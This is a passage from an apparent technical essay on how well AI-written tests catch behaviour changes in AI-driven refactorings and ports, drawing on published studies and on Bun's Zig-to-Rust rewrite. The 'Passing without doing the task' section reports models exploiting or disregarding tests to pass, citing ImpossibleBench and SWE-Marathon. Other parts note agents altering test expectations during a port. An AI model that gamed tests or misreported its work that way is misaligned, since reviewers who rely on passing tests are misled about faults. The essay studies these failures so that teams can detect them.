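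The researchers then followed 2,480 fault-enforcing tests through up to 49 later pull requests, putting each test's fault into every later version of the code. At the end, between 83% and 91% of the tests still enforced their fault. Almost all the others dropped out because developers had rewritten the faulty lines, and hardly any began to detect their fault. The projects' own tests failed on the fault at some later point in 36% of cases for SciPy, but only 6% for Qiskit and 8% for pandas.

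Faults also accumulated without interfering with each other. In simulated histories with up to 24 faults in the code at once, working tests still enforced 83% to 92% of the faults at the end. The projects' own tests caught at least 14% to 30% of them.

The faults behind these percentages are artificial, and Charoosaei and colleagues judged many of those that tests revealed to be obvious and unrealistic. They also excluded any fault that a model could not detect when given the correct code. They tested only Claude Haiku 4.5. A stronger model might notice more often that the code contradicts its documentation, but they suspect it might instead follow the instruction to produce a passing test more faithfully and enforce even more faults.

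A gate for refactorings can avoid enforcing new faults by taking its expected results from the old version. The researchers also ran the fault-enforcing tests on the code from before each pull request. Where a comparison was possible, 99.8% of the behaviour those tests enforced was absent from the old code. If the changes had been refactorings, running each test on the old version would have exposed nearly all the fault-enforcing tests. But many of these pull requests changed behaviour on purpose, so a correct test of the new behaviour could also have failed on the old code.

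The tests that gave no signal are a problem for any gate. They made up 41% to 70% of the total, even though the model aimed them at the lines the pull request had changed. A test recorded from the old version also gives no signal if its input produces the same result on both versions, as a 10 kg parcel does. The share of such tests would differ, though, because the fault in this experiment was not always on the lines the test targeted.

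### Writing a new suite after every change

Some teams may have a model write a fresh test suite whenever the code changes. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (Haroon, Khan and Gulzar, March 2026) examined how stable such suites are. Eight language models wrote tests for small Java and Python programs, and the researchers kept only the programs for which every test passed. They then edited these programs. Some edits changed behaviour, for example by ending a loop one step early, and others preserved it, for example by renaming a variable or adding an empty `else`. A new session of the same model, without the earlier tests, wrote a suite for each edited program.

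The researchers treated two tests as the same if they ran the same lines. After an edit that changed behaviour, the new suite had an average of 9.7 tests with no match in the old one and lacked 8.8 of the old tests, a churn of 18.5. After an edit that preserved behaviour, the churn was 22.7. The original suites averaged only about 13 tests, so the models replaced most of each suite even when the program's behaviour had not changed.

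The behaviour-preserving edits were larger, at 2.4 lines on average against 1.0, so this result does not mean that harmless edits change the models' output more than harmful ones do. The study reports no second run on an unedited program, so some of the churn may be ordinary variation between sessions. Whatever its cause, this instability is another reason for a gate to keep the suite made from the old version.

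In this study, the new tests had an average pass rate of 66.5% after edits that changed behaviour. Of the 23,977 tests that failed, 23,737 passed on the original program. In one example, a program counted the different strings in a list, and the edit made it ignore the last string. GPT-5.2, given only the edited code, wrote a test with ten different strings whose expected answer was 10, but the edited program printed 9.

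Haroon and colleagues regard this as a weakness, because the models had instructions to test the code they were given and seem to have relied on familiar programs from their training. The same tests would be valuable for checking a refactoring before merge, because they expect the old behaviour and fail on the new. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote such tests far less often in the experiment with pull requests. One likely reason for the difference is that the small programs came from a public collection of programming exercises, so a model could guess what they were supposed to do. A company's own billing rules would be much harder to guess. Haroon and colleagues also let a model repair tests that did not compile but did not push it to change an expected result until the test passed, which probably mattered too.

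A failing test alone is still weak evidence of a fault. After edits that preserved behaviour, the average pass rate fell to 78.9%, and the tests that failed were wrong. Part of this fall is due to selection, since the researchers had started with programs on which every test passed. Running a failing test on the old version as well distinguishes a wrong test from a faulty change, because a wrong test should fail there too.

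### Tests that are supposed to fail

Meta has built this comparison into its development process. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, January 2026) describes a system that looks for catching tests, which pass on the old version of the code and fail on a proposed change. The system runs overnight on spare computers and covers only changes that another program has flagged as risky.

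Meta generates these tests in two ways. The simpler method treats the proposed change as a mutant of the old version and has a language model write tests that distinguish the two. In the other method, the model uses the change's title, summary and code to infer what the engineer wanted to do, then lists ways this could go wrong. The model turns each risk into a mutant of the old version and writes a test that fails on that mutant. The system then runs the test on the real change.

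For comparison, the researchers also ran Meta's existing generators on the old version, without any information about the change.

| How the tests were made | Tests | Pass on old version, fail on change | Changes with at least one such test |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the old version only | 4,499 | 89 (2.0%) | 43 of 1,185 (3.6%) |
| From the old version only, guided by mutants | 754 | 6 (0.8%) | 5 of 322 (1.6%) |
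| Treating the change as a mutant | 1,621 | 41 (2.5%) | 26 of 654 (4.0%) |
| From the inferred intention and its risks | 811 | 52 (6.4%) | 49 of 617 (7.9%) |

These low percentages are not detection rates, because most changes at Meta contain no bug and many of the failures show something that the engineer meant to change. But the table suggests that a generator finds more differences when it is given information about what changed.

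Most of the work is sorting the failures. Rules give low scores to those that look like a problem with the test, such as a badly built stand-in for another part of the system or a requirement that entries appear in a particular order. Several language models also rate how likely a failure is to reveal an unintended change. After examining 600 failures by hand, Becker and colleagues concluded that they could discard those with the lowest ratings, which cut human review by about 70% and, they believe, lost no real bugs. The ratings were right about false alarms more than 98% of the time, but the researchers point out that nearly all the failures were false alarms, so rejecting every one would also have scored well.

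People reviewed what was left after filtering, then contacted 41 engineers between mid-September and the end of October 2025 to describe the difference in behaviour and ask whether it was intended. Eight engineers confirmed a real bug, and four of these bugs would have caused serious failures in use. About four in five of the messages were therefore false alarms. Engineers could dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes at most, without reading the test.

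Generated tests can stop serious bugs from being merged into a large working codebase. The deployment cannot show what share of bugs they stop, because nobody knows how many faulty changes produced no failing test.

Real bugs should be easier to tell from false alarms in refactorings, because no change in behaviour is intended. Under Becker and colleagues' rules, any specific change in behaviour after a refactoring or the removal of unused code counts as a sign of a real bug. Tests that depend on the code's internal structure would still raise false alarms. Meta's quick question to the engineer may also work less well for AI-written code, because a person who submits a change that nobody has read may not know what it was intended to do.

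### What detection depends on

In July 2026, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis measured how fault detection changes when tests are generated from faulty rather than correct code. As Charoosaei and colleagues report, tests generated from faulty functions detected about 14% of faults. Tests generated from correct functions detected considerably more, 25%, but still missed most of the faults.

The choice of model affects how many of the tests are usable. In Haroon and colleagues' study, the average pass rate after edits that preserved behaviour ranged from 55.9% for Nemotron-3-Nano, a small open model, to 90.9% for GPT-5 Mini. More capable models released since would probably write fewer wrong tests. The choice matters less if the expected results come from running the old version of the code, because the model then only has to select good inputs and the effects to compare.

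Generated tests usually find faults that cause a crash more easily than faults that produce a wrong value. Shamshiri and colleagues grouped the real Java faults by how the developers' own tests had exposed them. In the mathematics library, EvoSuite found 80% of the faults that showed up as an error and 56% of those that required a check on a result. In the Closure compiler, the figures were 30% and 18%. The date library Joda Time was an exception, with 43% and 80%, but it contributed only 27 faults. A generated suite is therefore more likely to stop a port that crashes on ordinary orders than one that charges 9 for a parcel of exactly 20 kg.

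## How often does code that passes its tests still behave differently?

A team that merges only changes that pass their tests needs to know how many of those changes still behave differently from the old version. Measuring this requires a second comparison with the old version, more thorough than the ordinary tests.

### Refactorings that pass and still differ

*A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) made this comparison for small Python programs. Six language models each refactored 364 programs from three collections of programming exercises, once to make each program faster and once to make it simpler. The prompts told the models to return a program unchanged if they could not improve it safely. The researchers then ran each refactoring and its original on 1,000 or 2,000 fuzzed inputs, and counted the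 pair as non-equivalent if any output differed.

Of the 4,368 refactorings, 830 were set aside because of compilation errors or timeouts. Among the remaining 3,538, 26% (933) behaved differently from the original program. The rate ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral, and simplifying a program was no safer than speeding it up. Of the 933 refactorings that changed behaviour, 202 passed every test that came with the exercise.

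| Collection | Tests per program | Refactorings | Behave differently | Differ but pass every test | Share of passing refactorings that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 1,507 | 333 | 69 | 5.6% |
| MBPP | 3.0 | 766 | 194 | 42 | 6.8% |
| APPS | 21.2 | 1,265 | 406 | 91 | 9.6% |
| All | – | 3,538 | 933 | 202 | 7.2% |

The last column can be calculated from the others if every equivalent refactoring passes its tests, as it should. For HumanEval, 1,174 equivalent refactorings and 69 with changed behaviour pass, so 5.6% of the 1,243 that pass behave differently. The same calculation gives about 5% for GPT-4o and 10% for Codestral, if the tests miss the same share of each model's faults. Passing the tests reduced the risk of changed behaviour from about one in four to about one in fourteen.

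APPS has nearly three times as many tests per program as HumanEval, but its tests missed a slightly larger share of the faulty refactorings (22% versus 21%). Dristi and Dwyer suspect that many of the extra tests follow the same paths through the code. The APPS programs are also more complex, which gives a model more opportunities to make a change that few inputs reveal.

The true share is probably higher than 7.2%, because programs that a model returned unchanged were counted as having preserved behaviour. The survey *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model that does this has not done the refactoring. Among the programs that the models did edit, the share that differ must be at least 7.2%.

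The fuzzer also misses some differences. *DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) tested a later version of it on pairs of programs known to differ. The later version found the difference in every pair where one program was a mutant of the other, but missed it in 8% of the pairs where the second program was a separately written solution to the same exercise. If the earlier fuzzer also missed 8% of the faulty refactorings, and the exercises' tests missed them too, about 10% of the passing refactorings had changed behaviour. The later version compares only returned values and printed output, so it would not detect a change in what a program writes to a file.

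### Do newer models break less?

Most of these six models date from 2023 and 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on the models companies use now. *REFINE* (2026) evaluates more recent AI refactorings, but it checks whether features of the code, such as the names and parameters of public functions, are still there. Between 82% and 90% of the outputs passed its overall check, but code can pass this check and still behave differently from the original.

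If a newer model changes behaviour in only 2% of its refactorings and the tests still miss 22% of those changes, about 0.4% of the refactorings that pass behave differently. But a strong model's mistakes may also be harder to detect. If the tests missed half of them, the share would be about 1%.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) provides indirect evidence about current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Agents added features to real Python projects, so they were meant to change some behaviour but preserve what earlier tests checked. Each agent received 20 requests in a row, and hidden tests checked both old and new behaviour after each one. In 23% to 43% of these runs, depending on the model, at least one request broke a previously passing test. If the risk were the same for every request, it would be about 1.3% to 2.8% per request. Later changes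 fixed only 14% to 33% of the failing tests, so a team that merges many such changes would accumulate faults.

### Six interpreters ported from C to Rust

A model has more chances to make mistakes in a larger program. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) ported six interpreters, programs that run code written in another language. Their system, Reboot, uses agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, and produces Rust with no unsafe code.

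Reboot starts by removing features from the C program until very little is left. The JavaScript interpreter mujs, for example, shrinks to a program that can only print fixed text. The agents port this small version to Rust and then restore the features in stages, passing a set of tests at each stage before they continue. Separate agents run the tests and review the code. Each port took 28 to 90 hours and cost $460 to $1,780. A person intervened 1 to 11 times per port, for about five minutes each time.

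Some of the tests that Reboot used came from the projects themselves. Where those tests ran too little of the C code, Wang and colleagues added more to bring line coverage to at least 70%. They also prepared held-out tests, which Reboot never saw. One researcher spent 10 to 20 hours on each program, writing about ten test programs by hand, expanding them with a coding agent, and checking the expected outputs by running the original C version.

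| Interpreter | Language it runs | Lines of C | Provided test files, all passed | C lines they cover | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wren | Wren | 8,325 | 851 | 88% | 134 of 146 (92%) |
| awk | Awk | 6,332 | 279 | 74% | 160 of 203 (79%) |
| gnu-bc | A calculator language | 7,525 | 134 | 85% | 99 of 126 (79%) |
| mujs | JavaScript | 17,090 | 187 | 88% | 163 of 218 (75%) |
| picoc | Part of C | 8,486 | 154 | 81% | 139 of 200 (70%) |
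| pocketpy | Part of Python | 23,271 | 83 | 81% | 125 of 203 (62%) |

All six ports passed every provided test, but each failed some of the held-out tests. Together they failed 276 of 1,096, or about a quarter. A gate that required a perfect score on the provided tests would have accepted all six, even though they behaved differently from the originals. The held-out tests explore each interpreter's features and are not a random sample of use, so this rate does not estimate how often the ports would fail in real use.

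Wang and colleagues also ran the mujs port on the official conformance suite for JavaScript, which has about 11,725 tests. The original C program passed 9,853 of them, and the port failed 1,585 (16%) of those.

Coverage predicted the held-out results poorly. The provided tests for wren and mujs both ran 88% of the C lines, but the wren port passed 92% of its held-out tests and the mujs port passed 75%. The number of test files predicted the results better, since wren had the most files and the best result, and pocketpy had the fewest files and the worst result. With only six programs and one port of each, this could be a coincidence.

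Wang and colleagues do not break down the held-out failures by cause. One likely cause is code that the provided tests never ran, which made up between 12% and 26% of the C lines. Some differences were also deliberate. When the picoc agents could not provide two operating-system functions in safe Rust, their human supervisor told them to disable both and show an error message instead.

### Two ports with the same perfect score

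To find out whether restoring features in stages helped, Wang and colleagues had the same agents port each program all at once. For wren, awk and mujs, these ports also passed every provided test, and for gnu-bc and picoc they passed 99%. On the held-out tests, these five ports scored lower than the staged ports, by between 6 percentage points (wren) and about 20 (picoc). Two attempts to port pocketpy this way failed, and the better one passed only 60% of the provided tests.

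The clearest contrast is between the two ports of mujs. Both passed all 187 provided tests, so a merge gate that used only those tests would have accepted both. But after small repairs to the test setup, the staged port passed 84% of the conformance tests that the C version passes, while the other port passed 36%.

These two ports' scores on the researchers' own held-out tests differed by only 9 points. Wang and colleagues think most of those tests may have been relatively easy, because one person wrote them in a short time. A held-out suite can therefore also underestimate how much behaviour has changed.

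Tests that compare only outputs also missed large differences in speed. The staged ports took between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long as the C programs to run all the provided tests. The version of awk that the agents ported all at once took about 71 times as long, although it passed all 279 tests.

### When the port should differ

Wang and colleagues tested whether Reboot removes the security faults that motivate such ports. They put 20 of the 30 publicly documented vulnerabilities in mujs's history back into the C code, ported the result, and ran the original attack inputs on both versions.

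They judged that the port had eliminated 14 of the vulnerabilities. In four more, the input no longer corrupted memory but could still make the program fail in another way, for example by running out of memory. The remaining two were still present. In both, deeply nested input makes the program recurse until it runs out of stack space, which safe Rust does not prevent.

One of the 14 vulnerabilities disappeared because the port limits how deeply its pattern-matching code can call itself, while the original C version has no such limit. Wang and colleagues warn that the model may have seen public fixes for these vulnerabilities in its training data, so it could have applied a fix instead of translating the original code. The limit is useful, but it shows that a port can behave in ways the old code did not.

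Another vulnerability involved a number growing too large for its allotted space. The port's debug build, used during development, stopped with an error, but the optimised build, which users would normally run, continued with a wrong number. Tests that run only on the debug build could therefore miss a difference that users would see.

### Why revising code until it passes inflates the score

When Reboot's agents added search patterns to the mujs port, the port first passed 122 of 168 tests, then 129, 143, 150 and finally all 168. The agents used failing tests to find faults to repair, so faults that no test revealed did not get the same attention.

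Suppose a first draft has 100 faults and the visible tests, which the agent can run, reveal 80 of them. The agent repairs those 80, which makes the code much better and raises the visible score to 100%. The score would also be 100% if the draft had contained another 200 faults that no visible test revealed, so it no longer indicates how many faults are left.

One reason to be cautious about applying the estimate of 5% to 10% to coding agents is that Dristi and Dwyer's models wrote each refactoring once, without seeing any test results. If a model discarded every failed attempt and started again, the share of passing refactorings that are faulty would stay about the same. Patching a failed attempt until it passes could raise that share, because code that was wrong in one place is more likely to be wrong in another.

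*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between visible and held-out test results on 30 programs that agents built from scratch. These programs had no old behaviour to preserve, so the results are indirect evidence about ports. The visible tests checked features one at a time, while the held-out tests combined them. The agents scored close to 100% on the visible tests but often much lower on the held-out ones. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out tests. Its commands worked separately but did not share the information needed when one query combined them.

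The largest gap was 21 percentage points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for programs over 25,000 lines. More rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap. Giving the agents visible tests that combined features shrank the gap from 35 points to 9 for the database, but widened it by 25 points for a C compiler.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. The compiler correctly handled all of the more than 900 C programs in the public suite its developers had used. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests but only 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all the failures involved invalid C programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that passes three values to a function that accepts two. The public suite checked only valid programs, so passing it didn't show how the compiler handled invalid ones.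 A parcel suite recorded from completed orders would have the same gap, because it would contain no orders that the old program rejected.

Testing small pieces separately can also miss differences in how the whole program behaves. *From Translation to Superset* (Wang and Sengupta, 2026) describes an AI-assisted port of Codex CLI, a coding agent, from 648,000 lines of Rust to 41,000 lines of Python. The port has 2,621 unit tests, but when its full agent first ran on 80 realistic tasks, it solved 31.3%, while the original solved 47.5%.

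One cause was that the port sent a request in a format the server rejected. The port then switched to an older way of contacting the server, so it kept working and the unit tests did not reveal the problem. Installing the port also changed the Python packages on the machine, which broke tasks that relied on them. After repairs, the port solved 42.5%. Even identical scores would not have shown that the two versions behave the same, because they could have solved different tasks.

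### Passing without doing the task

Most of the failures Zhao and colleagues examined came from incomplete work, and deliberate exploitation of the tests was rare. But models sometimes satisfy or alter tests without doing the task. In SpecBench, one program produced this way passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures this behaviour with tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by disregarding the instructions. GPT-5 passed this way in 54% of attempts on one set of tasks. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) reports at least one attempt to exploit the tests in 15 of 20 very long programming tasks, although no such attempt earned credit.

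These rates do not carry over directly to a port or a refactoring, which a model can usually complete legitimately. They may be more relevant when the work is too hard for the model. Wang and colleagues found that agents had sidestepped part of the process in both failed attempts to port pocketpy all at once. Tests are much harder to exploit when the agents can neither see nor change them.

### When one model writes both the code and the tests

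A model can also write a test that misses its own bug without trying to exploit anything. If it misreads "up to and including 20 kg" as "below 20 kg", it may write both a program that wrongly charges 9 at exactly 20 kg and a test that expects 9. The test then passes because it contains the same mistake as the program. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) calls this a common-mode failure, following earlier work by Knight and Leveson.

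Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, found this effect in five language models on Python exercises. Tests written after faulty code detected just over half as many faults as tests written from the task description alone. Prompting the models to reason step by step made no apparent difference. The exercises involved writing new code, so this result is also only indirect evidence about refactoring.

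When the expected results come from the old version, the model cannot write a test that enforces its own misreading of the program. But the misreading can still affect which inputs it chooses. A model that overlooks the boundary at 20 kg while porting the program may also fail to test that boundary.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model gets the boundary wrong in 10% of its ports. If an independent tester forgets to test the boundary 20% of the time, 2% of the ports contain the fault and still pass. If the model writes the tests itself and forgets to test the boundary in 80% of the faulty ports, 8% of all ports contain the fault and still pass, even though every expected result is correct.

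Having a second agent write the tests reduces this risk only if that agent does not pick up the first agent's misunderstanding, for instance by reading its code or explanation. Two agents based on the same model may still make similar mistakes because they share training data. *Who Verifies the Builder?* treats it as an open empirical question whether separate agents are enough or must also use different models.

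Asking an agent to review finished code is not a dependable substitute. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiments, agents were right only 53% of the time when judging whether an implementation worked. The agents' own tests barely reduced their chance of submitting faulty work.

Even when the model interprets the task correctly and writes correct code, its tests may cover only the behaviour it considered. If those tests later become the regression suite for a refactoring, a change that breaks only untested behaviour will pass.

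## What happened when large AI rewrites were merged on their tests?

The best-documented case is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript and TypeScript code outside a web browser. In May 2026 its team replaced 535,496 lines of Zig code with Rust code written by an AI model, and merged the change once it passed Bun's existing test suite. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and ran the port, describes the rewrite in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026).

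Sumner is not neutral. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did much of the port. His account is still unusually useful because it describes some faults in the merged code in enough detail to work out why the tests missed them.

### A million new lines in one merge

In Zig, programmers are responsible for releasing each piece of memory exactly once. Bun's developers sometimes released memory twice, too early or never. They ran a memory checker on every change and fuzzed Bun around the clock, but kept finding such bugs. Rust's compiler rejects many of them.

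Sumner wanted Rust code that looked like a mechanical conversion of the Zig, with as few changes in behaviour as possible. Bun's tests are in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both versions.

Sumner and the model first spent about three hours discussing how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and the model turned that discussion into a porting guide. After a trial on three files, up to 64 instances of Claude at a time translated all 1,448 files. For each piece of code, one instance wrote the Rust, two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

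This review caught faults that the compiler had accepted. In one, the port called a system library function to close a data channel, then released the channel's memory immediately. The library finishes closing a channel slightly later, so it would have used the memory after it was released, then released it again.

Once the code compiled, the failing tests became the repair list. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 within two days of the first full run. Eleven days after the start, on May 14, the port passed the whole suite on six platforms across Linux, macOS and Windows, and Sumner merged it. The change added just over a million lines.

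On Debian, a version of Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests that made 1,386,826 assertion calls, or about 23 per test. Sumner says the team didn't skip or delete any of these tests. The Windows suite had nearly as many tests (57,337) but made 27% fewer assertion calls.

Bun runs these tests with its own test runner, which was part of the port. A faulty runner could have made the suite pass by skipping tests or accepting wrong results. Before merging, Sumner checked by hand that the tests were really running.

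Sumner's chart of 135 test runs shows that at least two versions before the merged one passed on every platform, but several later runs failed on at least one. Some of those failures may have come from new faults, since the code kept changing, and others from flaky tests. If merging requires only one complete pass, a program that fails now and then will eventually meet the condition.

Passing the tests gave the team enough confidence to commit to the rewrite, but Sumner did not take it as proof that the port was ready for users. The official release came 14 weeks later.

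### Why the tests missed four regressions

By early July, eight weeks after the merge, the team had found and fixed 19 regressions. Sumner attributes most of them to code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently, and describes four. The explanations below of why the suite missed those four are inferences from his descriptions.

One regression broke hot reloading, which updates a web page while a programmer edits its code. The Zig code called a function that added a file to the reload list, and in the same line asserted that the function returned the expected value. The port put this call inside Rust's `debug_assert!`. The compiler removes the contents of `debug_assert!` from the optimised build that users receive, so the file was never added to the list. Tests on a debug build could not have detected this, as with the number fault in Reboot's port of mujs. To detect it,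 a test on the optimised build would have needed a particular kind of React project and a file that went out of date during reloading.

Another regression affected text in UTF-16, an encoding that uses two or four bytes per character. If such text had an odd number of bytes, the old version ignored the last byte and returned the rest. In the port, a Rust library function crashed Bun instead. Only damaged text triggered the fault, such as a file that lost its last byte in a download. The test suite evidently had no such input.

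The file-name fault came from a placeholder value that nobody replaced. Bun keeps a list of the file names it has encountered and extends it in blocks. The model set the block size to 64, where the old version used 2,048, and added a comment saying that 64 was a stand-in until a later phase. This cut the maximum number of file names from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. A test would have had to produce more than that many file names to expose the fault.

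The lower limit also exposed an off-by-one error that the model had copied from the Zig code. The Zig builds for macOS and Linux left out the bounds check, so they would have written past the end of the list if they had ever got that far. The Rust version kept the check and stopped the program.

The last of the four put a stray letter on the screen. Bun marks colours in its messages with codes such as `<r>`. The Zig version converted these codes before inserting package names, but the Rust version inserted the names first and then searched the whole text for codes. In the interactive update command, package names are links that end in a backslash. The search treated the backslash as part of the next code, so the package "oxfmt" appeared as "oxfmtr". A test that checked only whether the update worked would have passed.

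The 19 known regressions amount to about one per 28,000 lines of Zig. That is a low rate for 11 days' work, but it includes only the differences that somebody noticed. Held-out tests exposed further differences in Reboot's ports, but Sumner reports no such tests.

### A test that failed because the port was better

Before the merge, one test failed because the new version of Bun could do more than the old one. The test used a file in TOML, a configuration format in which one table of settings can contain another. The file had tables nested 25,000 deep, and the test required an error message. It was meant to check that such a file did not crash Bun.

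A parser reading nested tables uses some stack space, a limited area of memory, for each level. The old version ran out before level 25,000 and reported an error. The Rust version needed less space per level, so it read the whole file and failed the test, which expected an error.

Strictly speaking, the port had changed behaviour, because it accepted a file that the old version rejected. But hardly anyone would want the old limit back. The test used a depth of 25,000 only because that was enough to exhaust the old version's stack, and it needed a greater depth to serve its purpose on the new one.

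If nobody had been allowed to edit the tests, this one would have blocked the port. But if the agents writing the code can edit the tests freely, they can make any failure disappear. Someone other than the code's writer therefore has to approve each edit, and that reviewer needs to know what the test was for. This test's purpose was clear from its title: the parser should report an error "instead of crashing". A reviewer could not have judged whether the limit mattered from a generated test that only recorded "this file produces an error".

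Sumner's figure of zero skipped or deleted tests doesn't cover edits like this one. For a port of this size, an outsider would learn more from a list of every changed test expectation.

### What critics found in the merged code

About 4% of the new Rust code is inside blocks marked "unsafe", which the compiler checks less strictly. Sumner counts roughly 13,000 uses of the marker, and 78% of the blocks are a single line, such as a call to a C library. The port therefore removed less memory risk than the change of language might suggest, though Zig gave none of Rust's memory-safety guarantees for any of the old code. Reviewers can use the markers to find the code that needs closer checking, and Sumner expects the number of markers to fall as the team reworks the literal translation.

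The GitHub user michaellady (2026) gives a more detailed critique in *Lessons learned*, a personal analysis compiled with five AI research agents within days of the merge. It separates observations from inferences and gives the commands behind many of the observations. It also corrects an earlier version, which wrongly reported that the team never made an important fix. Its details are best treated as leads to check in the repository.

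Its most serious point concerns undefined behaviour. Rust's compiler may assume that while one part of a program holds an exclusive reference to some data, nothing else changes it. But Bun often runs a user's JavaScript in the middle of an operation, which can change the same data. The compiled program may then keep using an old copy of a value. According to michaellady, an audit during the port confirmed 23 such faults by inspecting the compiled machine code. The team fixed 22, and one function still lacked the fix two days after the merge.

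The same audit found 46 places that broke the rule but happened to compile correctly. Tests would pass there, and could keep passing until a new compiler version compiled the code differently. A test result applies to the compiled program, so it is weaker evidence about source code that the team will recompile with other tools.

Another audit listed 26 differences between the Zig and Rust versions, four of them serious. Branch names such as `divergence-fix-all` suggest the team started fixing them. But it deleted the audits from the repository just before the merge, which made it harder for outsiders to check which differences remained.

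The analysis also criticises three test changes from the last 48 hours, suggesting that the team was adjusting the suite to fit the new version. Judging by their titles, only one of the three supports this. It "recalibrated" the depth of the nesting tests, which agrees with Sumner's account. The other two made the gate stricter, one by reversing earlier edits to existing tests and the other by switching some tests back on. The reversal does imply that a person or an agent had been altering existing tests during the port.

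A stronger criticism is that the team had a working old version but never used its output to check the new one. The AI reviewers compared the two versions' code, and the test suite checked the new version against results that people had written down earlier. According to michaellady, no step ran both versions on the same inputs and compared the outputs. Doing that with damaged text files could have exposed the odd-length fault before the merge.

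The analysis also helps explain how the stand-in value of 64 survived. The agents had a standard marker for unfinished work, and no such markers were left in the merged code. But the model had described the 64 in an ordinary comment, which a search for the marker would not find.

### Checks after the merge

michaellady counts 22 further changes in about the first two days after the merge, most of them housekeeping. Five of the changes fixed defects, and one dealt with 36 security findings. The team discarded three automatic fixes for such findings, two because they introduced new memory faults and one because it did not fix the vulnerability.

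By July, an AI security tool from Anthropic had reviewed the code 11 times. The team had also started fuzzing all of Bun's parsers, which read formats such as JavaScript, CSS and TOML. Sumner reports 100 billion runs, which led to around 15 pull requests with fixes. Some of those bugs may also have been in the Zig version, so not all of them are necessarily regressions.

The new version reached many users well before its official release. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has used the Rust version since June 17, and Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed". Simon Willison confirms part of this on his weblog. He found the version number 1.4.0 and the names of 563 Rust files in an installed copy of Claude Code, while Bun's latest public release was still 1.3.14. Uneventful use in a popular program is good evidence about the features that program relies on, but much weaker evidence about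 the rest, such as the interactive update command with its stray letter.

Bun 1.4 came out on August 20. *Bun 1.4* (2026), the release post by Sumner and four colleagues, reports more than 2,900 fixed issues since version 1.3.0 and lower memory use. In Claude Code, typical processor use fell from 5.8% to 2.5%. These improvements do not measure how much old behaviour survived. By then the team had added many features, so a comparison between 1.3 and 1.4 would mix accidental differences with deliberate ones. The comparison would have been cleanest at the merge.

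### Smaller merges at GitHub and Microsoft

Sumner ported everything at once because a gradual port requires temporary code to connect the old and new parts. GitHub gradually ported its Copilot runtime, which manages sessions, tools and calls to AI models for its coding assistant. Stephen Toub, who led the work, describes it in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026). The port replaced TypeScript with more than 800,000 lines of Rust.

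InfoQ reports that the port took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, and that GitHub kept releasing new versions throughout. Automated tests and human reviewers checked the changes. Finished Rust parts could work alongside the remaining TypeScript through N-API, an interface that lets JavaScript programs call compiled code.

Pull requests averaged about 6,250 lines of the final code, and the team merged about 11,000 lines per working day, which left reviewers a lot to read. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, puts the cost of the AI model at roughly $120,000 and notes that no person read all of the Rust. Human review therefore only supplemented the tests.

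When a port is split into 128 merges, a problem that appears after one of them probably comes from a few thousand new lines, which the team can undo. After Bun's single merge, the search started with a million lines. Splitting a port doesn't make any single test better at finding faults, but it lets users run each finished part while the team works on the next, and they will try things that no test does. One drawback is that the code connecting the old and new parts can contain faults of its own.

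The team behind Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that carries out office tasks, moved the service from Python to Rust while customers were using it. In *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (2026), Microsoft engineer Bas Brekelmans writes that agents produced most of the project's code. Automated checks and AI reviewers examine every change, and engineers concentrate on high-risk changes and cases where the checks or reviewers disagree.

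On October 21, nine engineers merged 1,211 pull requests into Cowork's main branch. That is about 135 per engineer, or one every three and a half minutes over an eight-hour day. At that rate, most changes depend on the automated checks and the AI reviewers, and a weakness in the checks affects hundreds of merges before anybody notices it. Brekelmans recommends six practices, including testing the checks themselves.

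### Inherited suites and generated suites

Bun's port is only indirect evidence about generated suites, because its tests existed before anyone planned the port. Bun dates from 2021, and its suite grew with it. Some of the tests were written for Node.js, the older program that Bun is meant to replace. By version 1.2.0, Bun already passed 1,450 of Node's test files.

Git has an even older suite, which its developers have been adding to since 2005. GitButler, which makes software for working with Git, used about 42,000 of these tests to judge its own reimplementation of Git. Most of them run Git's commands from outside, so they can test a version written in any language.

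Copilot Cowork, by contrast, had its first commit in January 2026, so none of its own tests can have been more than ten months old when the team described the move to Rust. Agents wrote most of the code and may well have written many of the tests.

The age of a test suite matters because developers usually add a test when they fix a bug, so an old suite contains inputs that once caused problems. The TOML test seems to be one of these, since no ordinary settings file has 25,000 levels. A generator can record the old version's output for a million inputs just before a port begins, but the old code doesn't show which inputs caused problems years ago.

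People who write a test by hand also tend to check what they care about, while a recorded suite checks everything, so a port is likely to produce many failures like the TOML one. If there are thousands, a team will be tempted to let an agent update the expected results, and each careless update removes a check.

Passing a generated suite as large as Bun's would therefore be weaker evidence of preserved behaviour than passing Bun's inherited suite, and even the inherited suite missed at least 19 regressions.

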